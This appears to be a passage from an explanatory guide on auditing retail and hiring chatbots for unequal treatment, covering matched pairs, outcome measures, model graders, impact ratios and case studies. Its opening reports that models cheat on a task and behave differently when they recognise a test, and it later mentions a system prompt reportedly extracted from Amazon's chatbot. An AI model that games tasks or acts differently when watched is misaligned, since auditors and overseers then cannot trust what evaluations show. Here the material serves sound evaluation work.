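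A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested a single sentence in one artificial setting.

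None of these results concerns discrimination, and a retailer's chatbot may run on a smaller model that recognises fewer tests. Matched pairs also offer some protection, because a model that is more careful in every test may still be less careful with Lakisha than with the other customer. That protection is lost if the model recognises that it is being tested for bias and therefore treats both customers alike. A kettle complaint that begins "As a Black woman" for no reason makes a bias test easy to recognise.

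A model is less likely to label a conversation as a test when the case is realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of the conversations in which OpenAI had regenerated a reply, and almost 100% of conventional benchmark cases. The retailer should therefore base its cases on old customer messages, keep their typing errors, and use believable order numbers and email addresses. Nothing the chatbot can read, including the names of its software tools, should contain the word "test".

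The auditor can mix test conversations with real ones, after removing personal details, and ask the model which are tests. The auditor can also repeat some pairs with an added sentence stating that the conversation is a test. If the gap between Emily and Lakisha shrinks when that sentence is present, the model behaves differently when told it is being tested, and a small gap in the main audit deserves less trust.

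### A combination for each chatbot

The refund chatbot's first replies are easy enough to collect for all 1,000 matched pairs in the retailer's plan. The 450 routine refunds also need complete conversations, which a branching script can handle because the chatbot asks only a few predictable questions. The 250 disputed refunds vary too much for a script alone, so simulated users should play those customers. Their instructions should tell them to send short messages, hold back the order number until the chatbot asks for it, and object to the first voucher.

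The retailer then needs a small sample of conversations with real people to check the simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend a set of tasks that covers each area of use and includes both easy and hard cases. The retailer could recruit 40 speakers of each of two dialects and give each person four refund tasks. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected of their participants, these 320 conversations would take about 50 hours, compared with more than 300 hours for all 2,000 conversations in the full plan.

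The testers should write as they normally would to a shop. The retailer should assign account names at random, regardless of the testers' own race, so that it can measure the effect of names separately from that of dialect. Simulated users should attempt the same tasks, and the auditor should compare them with the human testers on each group's success rate, message length and how often customers object. If the human tests reveal a gap that the simulation missed, the retailer should investigate it, even if the simulated sample is much larger. The retailer can use the human transcripts to improve the simulated users, but should check the new version against different people and tasks. A human sample this small can expose a bad simulation but cannot rule out a modest gap.

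The auditor should test the screening chatbot mainly with scripts, because the main questions are fixed and the chatbot scores applicants on their answers. A simulated applicant might mention a forklift licence in one conversation and omit it in the next, which would give the two applicants different qualifications. The auditor should write a fact sheet for each pair, with a prepared answer to every likely follow-up question, and record which questions the chatbot asks each applicant. Simulated users are still useful beforehand for finding unexpected questions that the script needs to cover.

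The human testers for this chatbot should include older people, speakers of the local dialects and disabled people using their own equipment, such as screen readers. Each tester receives a work history and answers in their own words. Some will leave out a qualification, such as two years of forklift driving, unless the chatbot asks about it, as real applicants do. A script that always includes the qualification would never show whether the chatbot asks everyone about it.

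## How do you measure unequal service to customers?

A customer who gets a refund after a curt reply is better off than one who gets a warm apology and no money. An auditor should therefore measure several aspects of service and rank them by how much they matter to the customer. The table gives a reasonable order for the refund chatbot.

| Measure | What the auditor records for each customer | Difference that can be legitimate |
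|---|---|---|
| Money or other remedy | Value received, and days until it arrives | None if the facts are the same |
| Problem solved | 1 if the order system shows the right outcome, otherwise 0 | None if the facts are the same |
| Answer correct | 1 if the answer matches the policy or product page, otherwise 0 | Different wording of the same facts |
| Refusal | 1 if the chatbot declines a request it should handle, otherwise 0 | None if the facts are the same |
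| Needless clarification | Number of questions the customer had already answered | A question about a message that really is unclear |
| Turns taken | Messages the customer sends before the problem is solved | Extra messages the customer chose to send |
| Access to a human | 1 if a customer who asks for an employee reaches one, otherwise 0, and the wait | A faster route for a customer whose disability makes typing hard |
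| Tone | Ratings of respect and clarity | A reply in the customer's own language |

For each measure, the auditor subtracts one customer's result from the other's:

dᵢ = yᵢ(Lakisha) − yᵢ(Emily)

Here yᵢ is the value recorded in pair i, averaged over any repeated runs. The gap between the groups is the average of dᵢ over all pairs. If the measure is whether the problem was solved, a gap of −0.08 means the chatbot solved it 8 percentage points less often for customers with names like Lakisha.

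Some studies report the size of score differences without their direction. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, for example, reports the average absolute difference between scores, which can show that a chatbot is inconsistent but not which customers it disadvantages.

### Money and answers

The auditor should use the order system to record the remedy each customer received, because the chat may not match what the retailer paid. The scoring rules in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) deduct a point if a customer-service chatbot promises a voucher and then issues something else.

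The retailer also has to decide beforehand what a voucher is worth. If it values a $40 voucher at $30 in cash, a pair in which Emily gets $40 back and Lakisha gets the voucher has a difference of −$10. Averages can make rare but large losses look trivial. If Lakisha loses $40 in 25 of the 450 routine refund pairs and nothing in the others, the average loss is $2.22. The audit should report the 25 pairs as well as the average.

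An audit should separately measure payments that the policy does not require. The same scoring rules penalise a chatbot that gives a voucher without evidence because the customer is upset or makes threats. A retailer may prefer to be more generous, but a chatbot that pays every refund due and gives goodwill vouchers mostly to Emily still treats Lakisha worse.

A correct answer does not always solve the problem. The chatbot may correctly tell a customer that she qualifies for a refund but then fail to issue it. It may also wrongly tell her that the deadline has passed, and she may leave without asking for the refund. If the retailer records both whether the answer was correct and whether the problem was solved, it can tell whether to look for the fault in the chatbot's answers or in its connection to the order system.

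### Effort

A chatbot that answers a refund request with a link to the help page has, in practice, refused it. The auditor should list such evasions before the test and count them as refusals.

A clarifying question counts as unnecessary only if the customer has already answered it. For example, asking what is wrong with the kettle is unnecessary if the customer wrote "the lid broken", but not if she wrote only "it's no good".

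Comparing the average number of messages can mislead, because customers who give up have short conversations. Suppose the chatbot solves Emily's problem in four messages in all of 100 pairs. It solves Lakisha's in four messages in 70 pairs, but in the other 30 she gives up after two. Her average is 3.4 messages, so the chatbot appears to serve her faster. Leaving out the 30 failures would make the service appear equal. The auditor should compare the share of customers whose problem the chatbot solved within, say, five messages, which is 100% for Emily and 70% for Lakisha.

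The auditor should count transfers to an employee that customers asked for separately from those they did not want or need. Reaching an employee is good service for a customer who asked for one, but a transfer she did not want or need may only put her in a slow queue.

### Which differences are legitimate?

A difference in service is usually legitimate if it responds to a need the customer has expressed and doesn't change the remedy she is offered. For example, a chatbot can reply in Spanish to a customer who writes in Spanish, as long as it offers the same remedy it would in English. But if a customer named García writes in English, a Spanish reply fails this test because she gave no sign of wanting it.

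Dialect is more contentious. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) treats it as bias when a model favours Standard American English while the user writes in African American English. By that standard, a refund chatbot that answers everyone in standard English might count as biased. That standard seems too strict for customer service, where imitating a customer's dialect carries its own risks. When Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to imitate the style of messages in less prestigious varieties of English, in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, the models understood the messages less well and were especially prone to stereotyping.

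Simpler wording can be helpful or condescending. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that the readability of models' explanations depended on the dialect of the question. Replies to African American English scored 11% higher for reading ease in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training than in the ordinary version. The retailer can set one reading level for everyone and measure departures from it, so that it doesn't have to judge whether each simple reply is helpful or condescending.

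### The Rufus audit

Harvey and colleagues applied two of these measures, correctness and clarification, to Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. They used software to convert each one into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard American original as a sixth variety. They then made the questions progressively less formal by putting them in lower case, then removing the punctuation, then adding typing errors. With the unaltered version, this gave four levels of formality and 720 prompts.

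The researchers entered the prompts in the Amazon app and coded every reply by hand. They coded a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said that it lacked access to some information, and as incorrect if it contained a factual error. In one case, Rufus took "Olde TVs", a mistyping of "OLED TVs", to mean vintage-looking televisions. A correct answer about a particular product had to point to relevant text on the product page, and a correct answer about an earlier order had to link to the customer's list of orders.

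Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English. These differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Typing errors in the prompts worsened its responses, particularly in Singaporean English.

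Rufus failed far more often when a question about a particular product omitted "is". With questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?", it answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). With questions like "This jacket machine washable?", it failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. It may have treated these questions as lists of search terms, which also tend to lack verbs.

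The 144 cases appear to be versions of six product questions, so they provide less independent evidence than 144 separate questions would. A difference between 6% and 69% is still hard to dismiss. Leaving out "is" is common in African American and Singaporean English but not in Indian English, so the errors in Indian English must have another cause. A retailer could test its own chatbot for the same fault by checking whether "this kettle broken" starts a search for kettles.

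The audit used dialect generated by software, so it cannot show how Rufus served real speakers. Native speakers had checked the software's output in every converted variety except Singaporean English, the one with the most significant gaps. Conversion mistakes can exaggerate a gap, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which artificial dialect understated the effects of real dialect, so the direction of any error is uncertain.

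The researchers also built a copy of Rufus by giving GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone online claimed to have extracted from the real chatbot. This let them automate the test and expand it to 1,620 prompts. The copy had no access to Amazon's product data, so they could only measure how often its replies were unsure. It did worse in the same kinds of English as Rufus. On identical prompts, the two chatbots' replies matched in whether they were unsure more than 90% of the time.

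That agreement is weaker evidence if unsure replies are rare, because two unrelated chatbots that each give unsure replies 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance. An auditor who builds a copy should also check how often it gives unsure replies to the prompts where the original did.

### OpenAI's study of user names

Eloundou and colleagues found no comparable gap in quality when they changed only the user's name. Their study, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of which newer models have since replaced. They took 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users, sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or solving a maths problem, and generated replies for users with different names.

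GPT-4o graded GPT-4o-mini's replies to a random sample of English messages, using nine quality criteria that included accuracy, clarity and politeness. The grades did not differ significantly by gender or race. This is consistent with the Rufus result, because changing the dialect alters the words the chatbot has to interpret, while changing the name leaves the request the same.

The study also measured harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor when both ask the same question. Chance alone can produce such a pair. Suppose a model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

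net rate = stereotyped pairs − reverse pairs

In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be for a model that ignores the name. The average paired difference works the same way for refunds.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on random messages, but that average includes some tasks with higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o-mini, pairs that reversed a stereotype were about a tenth as common as pairs that matched one, so chance explains few of the pairs that the grader flagged. The rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's written profile, which is another reason to enter a test name the way the product does.

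OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the study dealt mainly with English, two genders and common American names. It covered only first replies.

### Equal access and unequal tone

A chatbot that refuses nobody can still treat users slightly differently in tone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with 30 requests for career advice. Each request began with a description of the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant, which gave eight versions. Neither model refused any request.

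The researchers then used word lists to count polite expressions, negative words and "hedges", such as "might" and "perhaps", and a standard program to score how positive each reply was. Hedging matters because a customer told "you might be eligible for a refund" is less likely to pursue a claim than one told "you are eligible". GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women (0.73 to 0.77, against 0.40). Llama's replies were less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (0.55 against 0.75).

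The hedging gap is small in practice. The researchers describe the scores as hedges per 100 words, but the published averages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests they are counts per reply. Either way, younger men got roughly one extra hedge in every two or three replies of about 150 words.

The difference may not be real. The researchers made 224 comparisons, covering 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models. About 11 of these could look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. They also collected only one reply per prompt from each model. They call the results exploratory, and a retailer should not delay a launch over differences this uncertain. The audit is more useful as a reminder that a refusal rate of zero is weak evidence of good help.

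Word counts also miss much of what makes a reply disrespectful. "Let me explain this slowly" contains no hedge or negative word, but a customer could easily find it insulting. Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to judge replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The speakers rated replies 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension when the message being answered was in a variety other than standard American or British English.

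### Checking a model grader

An auditor can count refunds, turns and transfers from the system's logs alone. Correctness, needless clarification and tone require judgement, and people take a long time to read 2,000 whole conversations, so many auditors will use a model grader, a language model that scores another system's responses. The grader may be biased too, so the auditor has to test it before relying on its scores.

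The first precaution is to hide the customer's identity from the grader. When Eloundou and colleagues told their grader which reply had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again when they swapped the groups, which was contradictory. They solved much of the problem by hiding the groups and asking the grader to match each reply to the group whose stereotype it would fit. They also showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because graders can favour the first reply.

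The refund auditor should remove names, email addresses and account history from the transcripts before grading. In the contact-centre study, adding an employee's past scores or similar background changed up to 16.4% of pass-or-fail judgements about the same conversation. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly, so withholding irrelevant information is safer than telling the grader to ignore it. The grader can judge tone from the chatbot's replies and a neutral summary of the customer's request, which also hides the customer's dialect.

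The auditor should then compare the grader's judgments with people's, separately for each group. Eloundou and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women to judge gender stereotypes, and equal numbers from the two groups being compared to judge racial ones. Each comparison used a small sample of reply pairs, with 50 for gender.

| What the grader judged | Correlation with people's average rating | Agreement on direction |
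|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the grader's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The grader was good enough to measure gender stereotypes, but its results for Hispanic users deserve little trust. An auditor who had checked it only on gender would have missed this. Changing the grader did not reliably help. Llama 3.1 405B had a much higher correlation on Hispanic–White stereotypes, 0.69, but slightly lower ones on gender and Black–White stereotypes.

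Raters from the affected groups are especially important for judging tone, because outsiders may not notice condescension. If speakers of African American English find a reply insulting and other raters do not, the auditor should report both sets of ratings instead of averaging them.

The last check is for dialect bias, which is common in models that evaluate text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during the training of language models, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American English than for mainstream English. They also often scored the mainstream version of a text higher.

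A model grader can show more dialect bias when it compares messages side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, because Harvey and colleagues criticise these tweet pairs for also differing in formality and swearing. Still, a grader that can see customers' messages should score one conversation at a time.

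A grader with the same weakness as the chatbot can hide unequal service. Suppose the chatbot asks a needless question in 10% of conversations in standard English and 20% of those in African American English. The grader recognises 90% of the needless questions in the first group but only half in the second, because it also treats "the lid broken" as unclear and marks the chatbot's question as justified. The measured rates are then 9% and 10%, so a gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 1.

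To check whether the grader treats dialects differently, the auditor can write 100 refund conversations and plant a fault in the chatbot's replies in half of them, such as asking for an order number the customer has already given. Speakers of each dialect then rewrite the customer's messages without changing the facts, while the chatbot's replies stay the same. The grader should find the same share of the planted faults in every dialect and raise false alarms at the same rate.

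Graders also need a separate check in each language the chatbot uses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that models comparing two answers in the same language did consistently better in European languages than in African ones. When the two answers were in different languages, the models tended to favour the more widely used language. A grader could therefore penalise the chatbot for correctly replying to a customer in Swahili. If a grader fails any of these checks for one group, people who speak that group's language or dialect should grade both that group's conversations and the matching ones from the comparison group, so that the same standard applies to each pair.

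## How do you measure unequal treatment of job applicants?

Suppose an auditor runs 500 matched pairs through the screening chatbot. In each pair, an applicant with a name like Greg and one with a name like Jamal give identical answers. The chatbot scores both from 0 to 100 and books an interview for anyone who gets at least 70. Both applicants get an interview in 220 pairs, and neither does in 240. Only Greg gets one in 30 pairs, and only Jamal does in 10. Six measures describe different aspects of this result.

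| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | Greg's score minus Jamal's, averaged over all pairs | 1.5 points |
| Flip rate | Pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs | 40 ÷ 500 = 8% |
| Net gap | (Pairs where only Greg advances − pairs where only Jamal does) ÷ all pairs | 20 ÷ 500 = 4 percentage points |
| Rank change | Average places lost when Jamal's name replaces Greg's in the same pool of applicants | 3 places |
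| Selection rate | Applicants advanced ÷ all applicants in the group | Greg 50%, Jamal 46% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate ÷ that of the most-selected group | 46 ÷ 50 = 0.92 |

The score difference is the most sensitive of these, because it picks up changes too small to alter a decision. Its practical effect depends on the cut-off. Losing 1.5 points makes no difference to an applicant with 90 points, but one with 71 falls below the cut-off and misses an interview. If the employer interviews the ten highest scorers instead of using a fixed cut-off, the rank change matters more, because losing a single point can move an applicant below several others with similar scores.

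### Many flips, small gap

The flip rate and the net gap can tell very different stories, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net gap.

In the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. It advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 of those pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%. Its net gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names implies that it advanced only the applicant with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the one with the White name in 1,460. Llama therefore gave different decisions more than two and a half times as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its net gap was only about 1.4 times as large.

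Llama's net gap alone doesn't show how often a name decided the outcome. In more than one pair in seven, an applicant lost a callback because of a name. The model ran at temperature zero, so random word choice should explain few of these cases. Some probably reflect quirks of particular names, but together they are still a good reason not to use the model for screening.

A model can also pass a test for racial bias but fail one for sex bias. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap but favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest racial or sex gap in the study. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men.

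These figures come from a very simple filter. The models received the employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date, but no description of the job's requirements. They answered "yes" or "no", so the results would not show a bias that cut an applicant's score from 90 to 75 without changing the decision. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the GPT-5 models can do before answering. An employer whose chatbot reasons first, or asks questions, would need to test that chatbot separately.

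### The same model, the opposite result

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes the method. The researchers used the 801 applications that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Each model summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then rated professionalism, experience, fit and whether to hire the person, all from 1 to 5.

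The models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants. According to the study's *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, the rating differences produced gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates. These hiring gaps were largest when only applicants with the top rating counted as hired. In early trials, a model's ratings of the same application varied by about half a point from run to run. The researchers wanted to detect differences of 0.1 points, which requires averaging over many applications.

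Most of these findings agree with Gao and colleagues' results for newer models, but the results for GPT-3.5 conflict. It favoured White names and men in Gao and colleagues' test, but women and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in the Texas applications. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and the jobs and instructions also differed. The written summary probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Gaebler and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left it out.

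This weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, since GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in their study. It also means that even a published audit of the same model may not show which group an employer's chatbot favours.

### The four-fifths rule

The auditor checks for disparate impact by comparing selection rates between groups of unmatched test applicants, whose work histories differ by group as they do in reality.

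Suppose the chatbot advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, the term in American employment law for a substantially lower selection rate. The rule's federal standing is now weak, and OPM, the federal personnel agency, has removed references to the guidelines containing the rule from its hiring regulations. New York City still requires employers to publish impact ratios.

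A low ratio can arise by chance when there are few applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a ratio below 0.80 as adverse impact only if the difference is also statistically significant:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time in a system that selected both groups at the same underlying rate.

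For the 400 applicants, p is 0.25 and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.043, or about 2.3, so the result counts as adverse impact. With 100 men and 100 women and the same selection rates, z would be only 1.6. The ratio would still be 0.67, but the auditor could not rule out chance and should test more applicants before drawing a conclusion. The formula assumes that the two groups contain different people. Matched pairs require McNemar's test instead, because the two results in a pair are linked.

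The ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates when a chatbot advances nearly everyone. If it advances 95% of men and 85% of women, the ratio is 0.89 and passes, although the chatbot rejects women three times as often. When selection rates are very low, a small difference can produce a low ratio. Rates of 3% and 2% differ by one percentage point but give a ratio of 0.67. An audit should report the selection rates alongside the ratio.

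The result also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the unaltered applications, Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants. The pattern reversed when the cut-off was lowered to 4, and the groups passed at nearly equal rates when it was lowered to 3. These estimates were imprecise, but according to the supplement, almost all eleven models could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

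An employer could exploit this by trying several cut-offs and publishing the one that passes. To prevent that, it should set the cut-off before the test, for job-related reasons, and also report the ratios at neighbouring cut-offs. Those ratios are useful later too, because a recruiter with too few candidates may well lower the cut-off.

### How pooling hides a gap

Employers often use one chatbot for several jobs. Suppose the warehouse tests its chatbot on applicants for two of them:

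| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift driver | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Packer | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

The combined figure passes easily because the packing job's results offset the forklift job's, but that doesn't help Black candidates who applied only to drive forklifts.

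Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.80.

They then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and could test 772 for effects on Black applicants. Of these, 10.62% showed adverse impact. The positions with adverse impact received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants,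 5.32% of the positions tested showed adverse impact.

With so many positions, some would fail by chance alone. The 10.62% figure is corrected for this, and without the correction it is 17.6%. The true figure could be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis excluded the smallest positions.

Even when similar jobs are grouped, a combined ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In business and finance, the combined ratio for Black applicants passed at 0.83, but 13.9% of the positions tested showed adverse impact. New York City's official guidance may make this easy to miss, because its worked example appears to merge data from several employers before calculating the ratio.

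Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the chatbot advances 60% of applicants for packing jobs and 20% for supervisor jobs, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men apply to be packers and 80% of the women to be supervisors, the overall selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The impact ratio is 0.54, although men and women who applied for the same job had the same chance of advancing.

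The pymetrics software scored how people played online games designed to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. It was not a chatbot, the games did not openly reveal anyone's race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a screening chatbot would fail, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for any tool. The warehouse should test enough applicants for each job to report that job's ratio separately.

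The records also show a harm that no single employer's audit could detect. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the software, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, which sent matched applications to large companies, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. If many warehouses buy the same screening chatbot, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them.

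### When measures disagree

Yashwant and colleagues, who work mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calculate nine measures in their audit method and set a pass mark for each. To illustrate the method, they had language models write résumés for 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate had a neutral résumé and nine versions of it with different identity signals. A program then ranked the résumés by how closely their meaning matched the job description.

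| Measure | Pass mark | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | at most 0.02 | 0.0074 |
| Average places moved ÷ size of shortlist | at most 0.50 | 0.533 (flagged) |
| Flip rate, in or out of the top 10 | at most 5% | 3.2% |
| Share of the top 10 who keep their place | at least 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Impact ratio, calculated from that share | at least 0.80 | 0.84 |
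| Share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | at least 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ranking quality, with more credit for qualified candidates near the top | at least 0.80 | 0.78 (flagged) |
| Gap in the share of qualified candidates who reach the top 15 | at most 0.10 | 0.04 |
| The same gap, or the gap for unqualified candidates if larger | at most 0.10 | 0.04 |

Seven measures passed for every version, and the other two produced four warnings but no outright failures. One warning was for candidates presented as older women with a disability, whose rank moved up or down by an average of 5.3 places although their scores barely changed. The other three were about ranking quality. One of those was for the neutral version, so it was caused by the program's accuracy, not identity.

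The flip rate understates how much the shortlists changed because it divides by all 500 candidates, and most of the 450 who weren't shortlisted were never close. A rate of 3.2% means that 16 candidates moved in or out of a top 10, eight in each direction. The five shortlists had only 50 places, so 16% of the shortlisted candidates lost theirs.

A more serious weakness is that the program ranked each version separately, so the older disabled women competed only with one another. If it had deducted the same amount from each woman's score, their order would have stayed the same, and the eight measures that use ranks would have missed the penalty. Only the change in score would have revealed it. The impact ratio in the table is also not the legal one, because the program always picked ten candidates from each version.

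An auditor of the screening chatbot can avoid this by placing each test applicant in the same mixed pool. For example, the auditor has the chatbot rank Greg among 99 other applicants, then rank Jamal, with the same answers, among the same 99. Comparing the two names' average ranks over repeated tests would show how many places an applicant loses because of the name.

The ManpowerGroup results are only illustrative, because the researchers ran the experiment once and used an alternating rule to decide which invented candidates were qualified instead of asking recruiters.

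### What the chatbot asks and writes

All of these measures start from a finished application, but a screening chatbot's questions also shape what the applicant says.

The auditor can separate the effect of the interview from that of the scoring by giving the complete fact sheets prepared for each pair directly to the scoring step. Suppose Greg averages 74 and Jamal 68 after the interview, but they average 76 and 75 when scored from the fact sheets. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 1, so about 5 points come from the interview. The transcripts should show which facts Greg had more chances to mention.

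The auditor should also list topics that the chatbot raises with only one group. If it asks women whether they can arrange childcare for early shifts and never asks men, the question is a problem even if it does not lower the women's scores.

Many screening tools also write a note for the recruiter, and bias in that note can be subtle. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington had eight language models write 1,920 conversations in which colleagues discussed job candidates of different races and Indian castes. They looked for seven kinds of harm, such as casting doubt on a group's competence. One model wrote that a candidate "might have trouble communicating" with a mostly White team, a remark that a filter for slurs would miss.

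The researchers labelled 100 conversations by hand and trained a model to check the rest. They found harmful content in 48% of all conversations and 69% of those about caste. One of the two ChatGPT models produced no harmful content in conversations about race but significantly more in those about caste. These models are long out of date, and the prompts raised race and caste deliberately, so the percentages do not predict what a chatbot would write today. The study's categories are still a useful checklist for reading recruiter notes, and its caste results show the danger of testing only the groups that developers have already worked on.

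### Spoken interviews

If applicants speak their answers, the auditor should measure how accurately the system transcribes each group. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate counts every word equally, but some words matter far more than others in an interview. Dropping "um" changes nothing, while turning "forklift" into "four lifts" may lose an applicant credit for two years of experience. The auditor should count errors in job-related facts separately. Comparing scores from the machine's transcripts with scores from correct ones shows how much the errors lower applicants' scores. Suppose they lower scores by an average of 4 points for speakers with an Indian accent and 1 point for other speakers. Transcription errors then account for 3 points of any gap between the two groups' average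 scores.

The Texas study by Gaebler and colleagues could not have detected this problem. Its transcripts came from speech recognition, but all eight versions of each application used the same real person's transcript, so any errors caused by an accent were identical in every version.

Some interview systems also show applicants a face. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people take a spoken interview with a lifelike AI avatar that appeared Black or White and male or female. Everyone received the same rejection. People whose race differed from the avatar's perceived more ethnic bias. Those who shared only its race or only its sex judged the interview less fair than those who shared both or neither. The experiment measured perceptions and does not show that any avatar treated people differently. An employer that adds a face to its chatbot should expect some applicants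 to suspect bias even where selection rates are equal, and could avoid this by leaving the face out.

### Disabled applicants

If some applicants cannot complete the interview, every measure that counts only finished interviews will be distorted. Suppose 100 disabled applicants and 100 others start the chat. The chatbot times out after two minutes of silence and works badly with screen readers, so only 70 of the disabled applicants finish, compared with 95 of the others. It advances 35 of the disabled applicants and 47 of the others, which is about half of those who finished in each group, but 35% and 47% of those who started.

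The auditor should calculate selection rates from everyone who started, and record where each person stopped. The rates for the two groups are 35% and 47% among those who started, an impact ratio of 0.74. Counting only those who finished gives rates of 50% and 49%, which makes the chatbot appear fair.

Averages are less useful for disability than for race or sex, because a chatbot that works for deaf applicants may be impossible for blind applicants to use. American disability law also protects an individual whom a test unfairly screens out, regardless of how disabled people do as a group. The audit should therefore include individual checks, starting with whether an applicant who uses a screen reader can finish the interview. It should also check whether the chatbot grants a request for more time or a phone call, or passes it to someone who can, and whether the applicant's score stays the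 same afterwards.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

A chatbot that chose applicants at random would have equal selection rates in the long run, but it would not help an employer find good forklift drivers. The employer also needs evidence that higher scores go with better work, and that a given score means the same for every group. With this evidence, an auditor can test Burrows's question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

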